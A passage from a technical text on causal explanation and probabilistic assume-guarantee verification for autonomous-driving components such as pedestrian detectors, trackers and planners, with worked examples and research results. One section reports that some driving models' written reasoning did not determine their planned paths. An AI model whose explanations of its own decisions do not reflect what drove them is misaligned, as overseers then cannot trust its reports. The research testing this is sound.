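where $y'$ means that the detector finds the pedestrian. If nothing confounds $X$ and $Y$, for example because testers assigned fog at random, then

$$\frac{\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \mathrm{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

For the two coins, this gives the whole range from 0 to 1. A more typical detector might miss 10% of pedestrians in fog and 2% in clear weather. At most 2% of scenes can then produce a miss in both kinds of weather, so at least 8% produce a miss only in fog. Between 80% and 100% of the misses in fog would therefore not have happened in clear weather.

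If a condition more than doubles the miss rate, PN is above one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. The test is conservative if there is no confounding, because PN can also exceed one half when the increase is smaller.

Assuming monotonicity would narrow the range to a single value, its lower end of 80%. This assumption is risky for a learned detector, because fog might hide a confusing background or reduce glare, and so help the detector find a few pedestrians it would otherwise have missed.

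Combining an experiment with a log can narrow the range further, even if the log is confounded:

$$\max\!\left[0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x'))}{P(x, y)}\right] \le \mathrm{PN} \le \min\!\left[1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid \mathrm{do}(x')) - P(x', y')}{P(x, y)}\right].$$

In the log from the previous section, 2.8% of all frames contain misses, made up of 1% with fog and 1.8% without. Suppose an experiment on the same mixture of scenes removes all fog, and the miss rate falls to 1.8%. The frames that were already clear account for all of those misses, so the detector would have missed nobody in the foggy frames without the fog. The lower bound is $(0.028 - 0.018)/0.01 = 1$, which means fog was necessary for every miss in the foggy frames.

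Tian and Pearl construct a similar case about a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. From the experiment alone, one might estimate PN at 12.5%. When patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. Together, the two studies imply that everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. The numbers are contrived, and the calculation requires both studies to describe the same population, so simulated scenes would have to match the mixture on the road, including features that nobody recorded. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that knowing part of the causal graph can also tighten such bounds.

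### What access to the component settles

An engineer who has the detector can store a foggy image, remove the fog and run the detector again, whereas a patient can't be observed both taking and not taking the drug. Everything else in the image stays the same, including any hidden feature $U$. In the coin example, one pair of runs would show whether model A or model B is right. With 1,000 foggy images in which the detector missed a pedestrian, the engineer can remove the fog from each and count how many of the missed pedestrians the detector now finds. The fraction found estimates PN for this way of removing fog, and the estimate doesn't require monotonicity. If the detector also uses earlier frames, the engineer has to store and edit those too.

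So the component's own input-output map is open to direct testing, at least for the inputs that the engineer tries. The uncertainty lies mainly in how scenes become images. For a scene condition $s$, such as fog with a pedestrian at 30 metres,

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \mathrm{do}(s)) = \sum_i P(i \mid \mathrm{do}(s))\, m(i),$$

where $i$ runs over the possible images, and $m(i)$ is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The engineer can compute $m(i)$ for any image by running the network. The probabilities $P(i \mid \mathrm{do}(s))$ depend on weather, streets, clothing and cameras, and access to the network reveals nothing about them. Nor does it reveal how often each scene occurs or how other road users react to the car.

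The tests by Foster and colleagues show how this matters even in a simulator. A tester can set how many pedestrians to request but not how many are on the street, because CARLA may create fewer if another pedestrian is standing at a starting point, and the pedestrians then move at random.

Foster and colleagues also changed the model of the car, which is unconfounded because the testers chose it. They scored each run by its penalty factor, which is 1 for a run without violations and 0.5 after hitting a pedestrian. The two drivers with trained networks, which had learned to drive a Lincoln, scored about 0.11 lower in a small BMW. The estimates were almost the same, at 0.115 and 0.102, when the team used half the data so that no route appeared with both cars. One driver without a trained network scored slightly higher in the BMW, by 0.013. The team found that some scenarios start the car in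 a position that already breaks a rule, such as just in front of a red light, and that the shorter BMW avoids this more often, so the effect was real but came from the scenarios rather than from how well the driver handled the car.

Under a given scene condition, a detector's miss rate on real images differs from its miss rate on rendered images by at most $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of images in the simulator and on the road. If the simulated rate is 3% and $\delta$ is 0.05, the real rate is at most 8%. For complete images, though, $\delta$ is probably close to 1, because small rendering artefacts often distinguish a rendered image from a photograph, and the bound then excludes almost nothing. A useful comparison has to be limited to image properties that affect the detector's output. Engineers can look for these by changing one property at a time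 and rerunning the detector.

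## Explaining a component's decisions with the causal model

Suppose a car fails to brake because its detector missed a pedestrian. Engineers may want to know which conditions generally make the detector miss pedestrians, what caused this particular miss, or what change would have prevented it. These questions can have different answers, and engineers can use the causal model to compute a different quantity for each.

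| Question | Causal quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions generally change the behaviour? | $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) - P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x'))$ | An average over many scenes |
| What caused this decision? | The actual cause of $Y = y$ in context $u$ | One occasion, as it happened |
| What would have prevented it? | The smallest change to some $x'$ for which $Y_{x'}(u) \neq y$ | The same occasion with something altered |

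The context $u$ contains the outside conditions and noise terms on that occasion. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) distinguishes type causality, such as the relation between smoking and lung cancer, from actual causality, such as the role of one radar defect in one crash. The luminance example dealt with type causality. Questions about one occasion require the model's equations as well as its probabilities. Data may not determine those equations, as the two-coin example showed, but for now we assume that the engineer has the correct equations.

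### When two conditions are each enough

The simplest way to find the cause of an event is the "but for" test, which courts also use. Under this test, a condition is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. The test fails when two conditions were each enough to produce the event. Suppose a detector missed a pedestrian when there was dense fog and a parked car hid the pedestrian's legs, and either condition alone would have caused the miss. If only one condition were removed, the detector would still have missed the pedestrian, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

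Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. In Halpern's later, modified version, a set of variables $X$ with values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** $X$ actually had the values $x$, and the outcome actually occurred.
- **AC2:** There are other values $x'$, and a possibly empty set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that the outcome does not occur under $\mathrm{do}(X = x', W = w)$.
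- **AC3:** No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

If we remove only the fog, the detector still misses the pedestrian, whether or not we hold the parked car in place. The fog alone therefore fails AC2, and so does the parked car alone. If we remove both, the detector finds the pedestrian, so the pair meets AC2. The pair also meets AC3, because neither meets AC2 alone. The actual cause is the fog and the parked car together, and each is part of that cause. Earlier versions of the definition also let the analyst hold other variables at values they did not actually have, which makes the fog a cause by itself.

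Holding variables at their actual values made no difference here, but it matters when one cause acts before another can. Suppose the car also has a tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next, and a fault makes it discard any pedestrian who appears suddenly from behind a parked car. On this occasion the detector misses such a pedestrian, so the tracker has nothing to discard, and the car does not brake. Let $M$ be the miss, $T$ the tracker fault, $K$ the event that the tracker discards a detection, and $N$ the failure to brake:

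$$K = T \text{ and not } M, \qquad N = M \text{ or } K.$$

If the detector had found the pedestrian, the tracker would have discarded the detection and the car would still not have braked. The miss therefore fails the "but for" test. But AC2 lets us hold $K$ at its actual value, meaning the tracker discarded nothing. If we then remove the miss, the car brakes, so the miss is an actual cause. The tracker fault is not an actual cause, because repairing it changes nothing as long as the detector misses the pedestrian. Removing both the miss and the fault also makes the car brake, but AC3 excludes this pair because the miss is an actual cause on its own.

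The three questions now have different answers. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in scenes of this kind, repairing the tracker alone would reduce failures to brake from 100% to 5%, whereas perfecting the detector alone would leave them at 100%. The tracker therefore matters far more in general, but the detector's miss was the actual cause of this failure, and engineers would have had to fix both components to prevent it. An investigation that stopped at the actual cause would leave the tracker's dangerous fault in the software.

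The definition also allows trivial causes. For example, the pedestrian's step onto the road is an actual cause of the failure, because without it there would have been no pedestrian to miss. So engineers have to decide beforehand which variables to consider.

### Searching for actual causes with a network verifier

Checking every possible cause quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With 20 variables, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

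Strobel, Azeem and Leue, in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026), turn the search into a network verification problem. Their structural causal model has only yes-or-no variables, which also serve as the network's inputs. The network makes a particular prediction if its output reaches a threshold $\tau$. The method then proceeds as follows:

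1. It takes candidate sets in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3.
2. For each candidate, it works out a region that contains all the inputs that could result from changing the candidate while holding some other variables at their actual values. To do this, it rewrites the yes-or-no equations as arithmetic, so that "a and b" can become a product, for example.
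3. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over the whole region. If the lower bound is at least $\tau$, nothing in the region changes the prediction, and the method rejects the candidate. If the upper bound is below $\tau$, everything in the region changes it, and the method accepts the candidate.
4. If the bounds lie on both sides of $\tau$, it computes tighter ones. If those don't settle the matter either, it splits the region by fixing one more variable and repeats the check on each part.

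A toy network is enough to follow the steps. Let $F$ be fog, $H$ a pedestrian half hidden by a car, and $G$ headlight glare, which occurs exactly when there is fog. The detector misses the pedestrian if the score

$$s = 0.1 + 0.3F + 0.2G + 0.3H$$

is at least 0.5. All three conditions hold, so the score is 0.9. The first candidate is fog. Without fog, the glare either disappears with it or stays because we hold it at its actual value, so the score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. These bounds are inconclusive. The method splits the region by glare and finds that the score is 0.4 if the glare disappears, so fog is an actual cause. Removing only the glare gives 0.7 and removing only the parked car gives 0.6, so neither is a cause alone. Removing both gives 0.4, which makes the pair a second actual cause.

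Strobel and colleagues criticise common explanation methods for treating the network's inputs as independent. In this example, without the causal model, such a method would remove the fog but leave the glare, obtain 0.6 and report that the fog made no difference.

Strobel and colleagues tested the method on a model of a security protocol, in which someone tries to steal a master key and a network predicts a risk score. They report that the method outperformed three others in most cases. Exhaustive search and integer optimisation soon became too slow, and a heuristic search often found only some of the causes. The researchers call these results preliminary and plan to test larger networks and real data.

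The method is designed to find every minimal cause up to a chosen size, but only for the causal model that the engineer supplies. A pedestrian detector takes pixels as input rather than variables such as fog, so the engineer would also have to verify it over all the images that each combination of conditions can produce, and no known formula describes those images.

### Removing and editing a driving network's inputs

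Engineers can study a driving network's general behaviour by changing its inputs and letting it drive. Li, Li and colleagues at Baidu (2024) did this in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* with an end-to-end network called DriveInsight. The network combined camera and lidar data into features arranged as a view from above. It also received structured information directly from the CARLA simulator, such as traffic-light states, obstacle positions and the route. The team set one input at a time to zero and measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

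| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| View from above | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |

The view from above also contains obstacles, so the network can avoid a car without the separate list, and this result doesn't show that it ignores obstacles. Li and colleagues suggest the same reason for the small effect of the map. Removing one input at a time is a "but for" test, and it fails here for the same reason as in the fog example.

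The result was clearer when they edited inputs instead of removing them. Changing only the detailed route or only the target point had little effect on where the car went. When they changed both, the car followed the new instructions, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. Yet setting either input to zero had ruined the driving score. An input set to zero still gives the network a value, and the network may treat a target point of zero as a destination at the car's own position. So an engineer who reports that an input matters should also report what replaced it.

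The traffic-light edit is easier to interpret. When the team changed a green light to red in the structured input, the car braked before the stop line, which shows that the network used that input. Because the simulator supplied the colour, the test doesn't show whether the network could recognise a red light in a camera image.

### Building named concepts into the network

A concept such as "left turn" is harder to intervene on if no single part of the network represents it. Rountree and colleagues address this with CCW-Net, a wrapper around a trained network. They freeze the original network and discard its final output. A new encoder converts the network's last internal layer into one vector for each named concept. The vector's length records whether the concept is present, and its direction can record how the concept appears. A new head computes the action from these vectors alone, so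 anything that influences the action must pass through a named concept.

That doesn't ensure that the right concepts do the work. The head could steer left using the vector for "straight". Training therefore includes losses, which are penalties for violating certain requirements. Let $h$ be the head, $M$ the concept vectors for one input, and $\mathbf{0}$ the state in which all the vectors are zero. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the head's output when we start from $\mathbf{0}$ and switch on only concept $j$. The three main losses penalise departures from these equations:

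- Necessity: $h(M_{j \leftarrow \tilde{M}_j}) = h(M)$ for every absent concept $j$. Here $\tilde{M}_j$ is a vector that a separate generative model produces for the case in which the concept is present. Swapping it in should not change the action.
- Sufficiency: $h(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_{j \text{ present}} \Delta_j = Y$, where $Y$ is the expert's action. The contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to that action.
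- Independence: $h(M) - h(\mathbf{0}) = \sum_j \Delta_j$. The separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

An optional fourth loss stops one present concept from carrying nearly all of the effect.

The name "necessity loss" is misleading. Tian and Pearl call a cause necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, but this loss never removes a concept that is present. It also conflicts with the independence loss. If contributions added up for every combination of concepts, switching on "left" would turn the car left even on a straight road, and the necessity loss would penalise this. The independence loss covers only combinations that occur in the training data, so the network can partly avoid the conflict.

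Rountree and colleagues measured the result by comparing groups of test inputs whose labels differed in one concept. They mixed concept vectors from similar inputs in the two groups and recorded how much the head's output changed when they switched each vector. From these changes they calculated the share of the total effect due to the concepts present. Their baseline was CW-Net, an earlier wrapper trained without the causal losses.

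| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without causal losses | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| CarRacing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

The aircraft task has four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive", two of which are always present. CarRacing has three, one of which is present. CW-Net's shares are therefore what we would expect if all concepts had equal influence, even though it identified the concepts with at least 90% accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture. In CarRacing, the causal losses added only 2.3 percentage points, well within the measurement uncertainty.

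This is good evidence that a concept can be accurate without driving the output. In another aircraft test, the team made 10% of the training labels wrong. Concept accuracy barely changed, but the share of the effect carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. With iVAE, the method for recovering hidden factors from labelled data, that share was only 47.6%, even though iVAE separated the factors almost perfectly.

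Rountree and colleagues stress that these are effects of concepts on the output inside the wrapper, not effects of the inputs. If switching off "left" changes the steering, we still don't know what in the image switched that concept on. It might be the curve of the road or a shadow that often falls on left-hand bends. They are also not effects inside the original network, whose output the wrapper replaces, so the explanations apply to a car only if it drives with the wrapper. In CarRacing, the wrapper reproduced the expert's actions less accurately than CW-Net, with a squared error of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015, although both completed the track.

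### Explaining why another driver reacted

A driving component's decision often depends on what another vehicle does. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, explain such interactions by estimating what a driver wanted. Their earlier method compared simulated outcomes using a fixed reward, which performed poorly. The new method learns the reward's weights from a single decision.

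The method simulates other actions the driver could have taken and records the resulting lane changes, final speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and collision forces. Each action receives a target reward of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ measures how much its outcome differs from what actually happened. Linear regression then finds the goal weights that best reproduce these rewards. For example, if only actions that kept a long distance to the vehicle ahead led to outcomes similar to the actual one, that distance will tend to get a large weight.

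The method then plans the driver's action in two simulations, one that matches the recording and one in which the second vehicle never took the action in question. If the best plans differ by more than a threshold, the method infers that the second vehicle's action caused the driver's decision. The weights add a motive to the explanation. In an example from Howard and colleagues, one driver slowed down because another overtook and because the first driver prioritized safety.

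Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from highD, the motorway dataset, in which two cars drove close together in one lane. The method had to find the link between these cars and no link to other vehicles. At thresholds above zero, its F1 score reached 0.768 and its recall, the share of real links it found, reached 0.835. It was much more precise than the reward-based version of the earlier method, but another version of that method had a higher F1 score.

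In one example, where a lane branched, the method reported a causal link between two vehicles that probably did influence each other, but it did so for the wrong reason. It reported the link because the driver's planned action differed between the two simulated worlds. Both plans took the driver off the road, and no real driver would have followed either.

The explanations also depend on which goals people chose to include in the reward. Howard and colleagues note that if these goals omit something a driver cared about, the regression may give weight to other goals instead. These methods are useful for human drivers because nobody can rerun a person's decision. An engineer can run a learned planner in both simulated worlds, so there is no need to guess its goals.

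### Whether an explanation is faithful

One objection to all these methods is that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what determined the component's output. The problem is especially serious for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and produce both a planned path and a written explanation. Such a model might output the explanation that the car is slowing for a pedestrian when something else determined the planned path.

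*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests what these models understand about causes in driving scenes. It sorts the visible objects in each scene into three groups. An active object is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's motion, such as the green light that lets it proceed. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, has no effect now but could have one within half a second. A distractor, such as a car parked out of the way, fits neither description.

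The team used 850 recorded scenes to produce 7,285 questions about causes, interventions and counterfactuals, along with 1,000 paths that the car might have taken in altered scenes. A language model drafted the causal graphs, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. The team later checked 365 questions and found errors in 0.82%. Nobody can observe the correct path for an altered scene, so the team generated these paths and checked whether they led to collisions or left the road.

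The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. It was a general-purpose model, not one trained for driving. Four models scored below chance, perhaps partly because the team counted unreadable answers as wrong. Four of the driving models each share a language network with a general-purpose model, and they scored 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points lower than that model. When a question described an altered scene, most models either changed their path too much or barely changed it.

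Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with the error of the planned paths in the original scenes. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relation is still possible. The benchmark questions also test whether a model can reason about the scene, not whether its explanations of its own decisions are faithful. A model could answer every question correctly and still plan its path in a way unrelated to its answers.

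Chembu and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by replacing the models' written reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions and checking whether the planned path changed. Alpamayo-1.5's path never changed. The path planned by OpenREAD, another driving model, stayed the same whenever the model was given the images. In these cases, the written reasoning did not determine the path. The test covered only one scene, so it shows that unfaithful reasoning can occur but not how often.

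In the tests on CCW-Net and DriveInsight, engineers change a possible influence on the output and run the component again to see whether the output changes. A causal model learned from logs needs this check too, because it is separate from the detector whose failures it explains. If the model attributes 100 missed pedestrians to fog, but the detector finds only 60 of them when the fog is removed from the same images, the explanation was wrong for the other 40, at least for this way of removing fog.

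The engineer should also edit something that is irrelevant in the causal model, such as the colour of a distant building, because the editing itself may change the detector's output. These checks apply the test for causal abstraction to individual failures. None of the studies above runs such a test on a complete causal model of a driving component.

### Dividing liability among suppliers

Explaining a car's failure has financial consequences when several companies supplied its parts. Aryan and colleagues propose a formula that a manufacturer and its suppliers could write into their contracts. Each component has a specification, which defines what it should output for each input, and an implementation, which is what the supplier delivered. Fixing a component means replacing its implementation with its specification. A set of components caused the failure if fixing all of them would have prevented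 it and fixing only some of them would not.

One example is an emergency-braking system that brakes too hard. The speedometer reading, radar reading and braking coefficient should each be 10, but they are $A = 20$, $B = 20$ and $C = 18$. The last component should add 10 to the largest of $AB$, $AC$ and $BC$, but it adds 20. The resulting braking force is 420, and a force of 250 or more counts as a failure.

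| Fixed components | Force | Excess over 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 170 |
| Speedometer | 380 | 130 |
| Radar | 380 | 130 |
| Coefficient | 420 | 170 |
| Last component | 410 | 160 |
| Any two of speedometer, radar and coefficient | 220 or less | 0 |

No single repair prevents the failure, but fixing any two of the first three components does. To find the speedometer's share, we measure how much fixing it helps after one of the other two has been fixed. Fixing the speedometer removes an excess of 130 if the radar is already fixed and 170 if the coefficient is, for an average of 150. The radar's average is also 150, and the coefficient's is 130. Scaling these averages to add up to 100% gives the speedometer and the radar about 35% of the liability each and the coefficient about 30%. The last component receives none, because its error was too small to matter.

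Aryan and colleagues limit the size of the sets to keep the calculation fast. They compared their formula with Shapley values, a standard game theory method that averages each participant's contribution over all possible groups. On randomly generated linear systems with 5 to 14 components, the two methods usually gave identical shares. With sets of up to three components, the total difference between the shares exceeded 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 2, in at most 7.3% of systems. This supports the formula as a quick approximation to Shapley values, but the test involved no real crashes, and agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is fair.

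The formula uses "but for" causes because Halpern and Pearl's actual causes are harder to compute, and this choice can change who pays. In the earlier example, the detector missed a pedestrian whom the faulty tracker would have discarded anyway. The car would have braked only if both components had been fixed, so under the formula their suppliers would share the liability equally. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the miss was the actual cause and the tracker fault was not, so the detector's supplier would pay everything. Aryan and colleagues note that their framework also works with other definitions of cause, so the parties would have to agree on one in advance.

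Another problem is that a learned detector usually has no specification to substitute for it. If the contract specifies a perfect detector, the supplier may be liable for misses even in fog so dense that no camera could show the pedestrian. Aryan and colleagues also allow specifications with a range of acceptable values, which suits a speedometer with a tolerance of 1 metre per second. But a realistic specification for a detector would limit how often it misses pedestrians under stated conditions. A single miss doesn't violate a 1% limit, so the parties would also need a rule for misses that the contract allows.

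## Probabilistic assume-guarantee reasoning

The contracts in the traffic-light example were plain sentences, and it was easy to see that they fitted together. For a system with dozens of components, engineers need exact definitions of what it means to satisfy a contract, replace one contract with another and combine two contracts. Such definitions exist for strict contracts. Researchers have extended them to probabilities in several ways, and a figure such as 98% means something different in each.

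### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A run is a record of how all the relevant quantities change during one use of the system. For a car that meets a pedestrian, it might contain the light, the distance, the detector's output and the car's speed at every moment. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general model of contracts based on such behaviours, and Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, use a version that needs only set operations. A component $M$ is the set of runs that it allows. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ contains the runs that meet the assumption and $G$ those that meet the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if

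$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

In runs that violate the assumption, the component may do anything. We can therefore add all those runs to $G$ without changing what the contract requires, and the formulas below use this larger $G$.

A contract $(A, G)$ refines another contract $(A', G')$ if $A \supseteq A'$ and $G \subseteq G'$, meaning it assumes less and guarantees more. For example, a detector contract that covers daylight and dusk refines one that has the same guarantee but covers only daylight. Any component that satisfies the first contract also satisfies the second.

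To compose two contracts, we take

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2),$$

where $\neg$ stands for all runs outside a set. The formula for $A$ looks strange, but an example makes it clearer. Let $L$ be the runs with a pedestrian within 30 metres in daylight, $D$ the runs in which the detector reports the pedestrian in time, and $S$ the runs in which the car stops in time. The detector's contract is $(L, D)$ and the contract for the brakes is $(D, S)$. The composed assumption works out as $L \cup (D \cap \neg S)$. The surroundings no longer have to provide $D$, because the detector guarantees it whenever $L$ holds. The extra runs in $D \cap \neg S$ make no difference, because working brakes never produce them. The composed contract refines $(L, S)$, which is the property we want for the whole car.

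Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts, together they satisfy the composed contract. Composition also preserves refinement, so a supplier can replace a detector with one that has a stronger contract without anyone having to repeat the proof for the brakes.

### Where the probability goes

One way to weaken the guarantee is to require that "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" is true with high probability:

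$$P(\neg A \cup G) \ge p.$$

We can call this an implication bound. Delahaye and Caillaud use one in their contract, which includes a probability distribution for some of the component's inputs. The component satisfies the contract with level $\beta$ if, with probability at least $\beta$, those inputs have values that ensure the component meets the guarantee whatever values the other inputs take. Because the distribution is part of the contract, a carmaker can give the distribution to a supplier and ask for a component that satisfies the contract in 90% of runs.

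A component can meet an implication bound simply because the assumption rarely holds. The three hypothetical detectors below all reach 98%.

| Frames that meet the assumption | Miss rate in those frames | Frames in which the implication holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 98% |
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 2% | 100% | 98% |

The last detector never finds anyone. To limit the miss rate to 2% when the assumption holds, the contract would have to require $1 - 0.02 \times 0.02$, or 99.96%. That threshold would be too low if the car moved to a region where only 0.2% of frames met the assumption, because it would allow a miss rate of 20% there.

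A conditional bound, $P(G \mid A) \ge p$, avoids this problem, and it is probably what most people mean by "the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians in daylight". But refinement may not preserve it, because the bound can fail under a narrower assumption. Suppose 90% of the frames that meet the assumption show full daylight, with a miss rate of 1%, and 10% show dusk, with a miss rate of 11%. The overall miss rate is 2%. A customer who drives only at dusk makes a narrower assumption, which a strict contract would cover, but gets a miss rate of 11%. An implication bound carries over to narrower assumptions, because narrowing $A$ can only add runs to $\neg A \cup G$.

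A contract can also restrict the whole distribution of behaviours. It might allow a miss rate of 1% within 20 metres and 5% beyond, and limit how often the detector misses the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. Perception abstractions, which give a distribution of outputs for each state of the world, can serve as such contracts. Unlike a single percentage, they can represent dependence between frames, but engineers have to estimate many more numbers.

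### A detector and its brakes

The simplest useful calculation combines two conditional bounds. Suppose a detector fails to report a pedestrian in time with probability at most 0.02 under its assumption $A$, and braking fails with probability at most 0.001 given that the detector has reported the pedestrian. The car can fail to stop because of a late or missing report, or because braking fails after a timely one. These two cases cannot occur together, so their probabilities add:

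$$P(\text{no stop} \mid A) \le 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021.$$

The calculation uses the following premises:

- The detector misses its deadline in at most 2% of encounters that meet $A$.
- Braking fails in at most 0.1% of the encounters that meet $A$ and in which the detector meets its deadline.
- Whenever the detector meets its deadline and braking works, the car stops in time.
- Both figures refer to the same mixture of encounters, and both teams use the same deadline.

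The second premise is easy to get wrong. Suppose $A$ covers only driving in rain, while the brake supplier measured 0.1% over all weather. If 10% of the supplier's tests took place in rain and all the failures happened in those tests, braking fails in 1% of rainy encounters, and the bound rises to about 0.03. The 2% also has to be a rate per encounter. Converting a miss rate per camera frame into a rate per encounter requires knowing how misses in successive frames are related.

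The third premise implicitly assumes that the planner turns a timely report into a timely braking command. If the planner might fail to do this, the sum must also include its probability of failure.

The bound also covers only encounters that meet $A$. If 5% of encounters do not meet it, and nobody knows how the car behaves in them, the bound for all encounters is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.021$, or about 7%.

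The list doesn't include independence. An engineer could also multiply the two probabilities, since the probability of a timely report followed by working brakes is at least $0.98 \times 0.999 = 0.97902$. This doesn't require independence either, because 0.999 is already conditional on the report. Multiplying would require independence if the engineer knew only that braking fails in 0.1% of all encounters that meet $A$, because all of those failures might coincide with timely reports, and the car would then stop in only 97.9% of encounters.

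The difference is tiny here but large for backup systems. If a second sensor also misses 2% of pedestrians, and the two sensors' misses are independent, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.04%. Without independence, both sensors might miss exactly the same pedestrians, so the upper bound on the joint rate stays at 2%.

A failure rate of 0.021 is one failure in about 48 encounters, far too many for a real car. The sum shows that even perfect brakes would only lower the rate to 0.02, so most of the improvement has to come from other parts of the system.

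### A proof rule for probabilistic automata

Adding two numbers is enough when each component acts once, but real components exchange many messages, and the order can matter. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues prove a rule for such systems, which they model as probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has a set of states, each of which may allow one or more actions. The model does not specify which action happens, but it gives the probability of each next state after an action. A strategy, called an "adversary" in this literature, chooses the actions, and a property counts as proved only if it holds under every strategy. Automata that run in parallel perform their shared actions together.

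In their example, a controller $M_1$ powers down a device $M_2$. The controller should send a warning and then a shutdown command, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always shuts down correctly if warned, but fails with probability 0.1 if not. The property $G$, that the device never fails, therefore holds with probability at least $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.98$.

To prove this without building the combined model, they use statements of the form $\langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A}\, M\, \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G}$. This means that under every strategy for which $A$ has probability at least $p_A$, $G$ has probability at least $p_G$. Both $A$ and $G$ are safety properties, which means that a finite sequence of actions is always enough to show a violation. The rule is

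$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1\, \langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A} \qquad \langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A}\, M_2\, \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G}}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G}}$$

If the two statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. Here $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the combined system, and the assumption "true" means that nothing is assumed. $A$ may refer only to actions of $M_1$, and $G$ only to actions of $M_2$ or those in $A$. In the example, $A$ is "no shutdown before a warning", with $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_G = 0.98$.

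The proof starts with an arbitrary strategy for the combined system. Restricted to $M_1$, it is one of the strategies covered by the first premise, so $A$ has probability at least $p_A$. This probability is the same in the combined system because $A$ depends only on what $M_1$ does. Restricted to $M_2$, the strategy therefore meets the condition in the second premise, so $G$ has probability at least $p_G$. Since the strategy was arbitrary, the conclusion holds for all strategies.

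A program checks the second premise by searching for a strategy that satisfies $A$ often enough and still violates $G$ too often. This search is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. The worst strategy in the example sends the warning with probability 0.8 and goes straight to shutdown otherwise. It makes the device fail with probability exactly 0.02, so this assumption cannot give a better guarantee.

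When the two automata take a step together, the model draws their next states independently, although the premises don't require the components to fail independently. The proof therefore can't account for a common cause that the model omits. If heavy rain can both blind a camera and weaken the brakes, the engineer has to model the rain explicitly, for example as a third automaton that shares actions with both.

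#### Speed and tightness

Kwiatkowska and colleagues implemented the rule as an extension of PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models. In one model, three processes on a network use random coin flips to reach a common decision. The complete model had about 150 million states, and PRISM took almost 22 hours to check it. The compositional method took just over six minutes and gave the same probability of error. PRISM ran out of memory on versions with over a billion states, which the compositional method checked in under eight minutes.

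The bounds were much looser in a second case, a protocol that a new device uses to choose a network address. For one setting, the true probability of error was $9.5 \times 10^{-10}$, but the compositional bound was $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$, more than 9,000 times as high. A bound this loose is still valid, but a developer who relies on it to show that an accident is extremely rare could fail even if the system is safe enough.

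#### Loops and independent parts

The rule needs an assumption that $M_1$ satisfies in any surroundings. In a driving loop, however, the detector's performance may depend on the car's speed, which in turn depends on the detector. Kwiatkowska and colleagues offer a circular rule for such cases, which has to start from a property that one component guarantees on its own. An engineer could first prove that the planner and brakes keep the speed below a limit whatever the detector reports, then that the detector reports pedestrians in time at those speeds, and finally that the car stops after such a report.

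Another of their rules does use independence, for components that share no actions. In their example of $n$ fair coins, independence implies that at least one coin shows heads with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, whereas without it we know only that the probability is at least 1/2. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) later added more rules and full proofs.

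### Finding the assumption with L*

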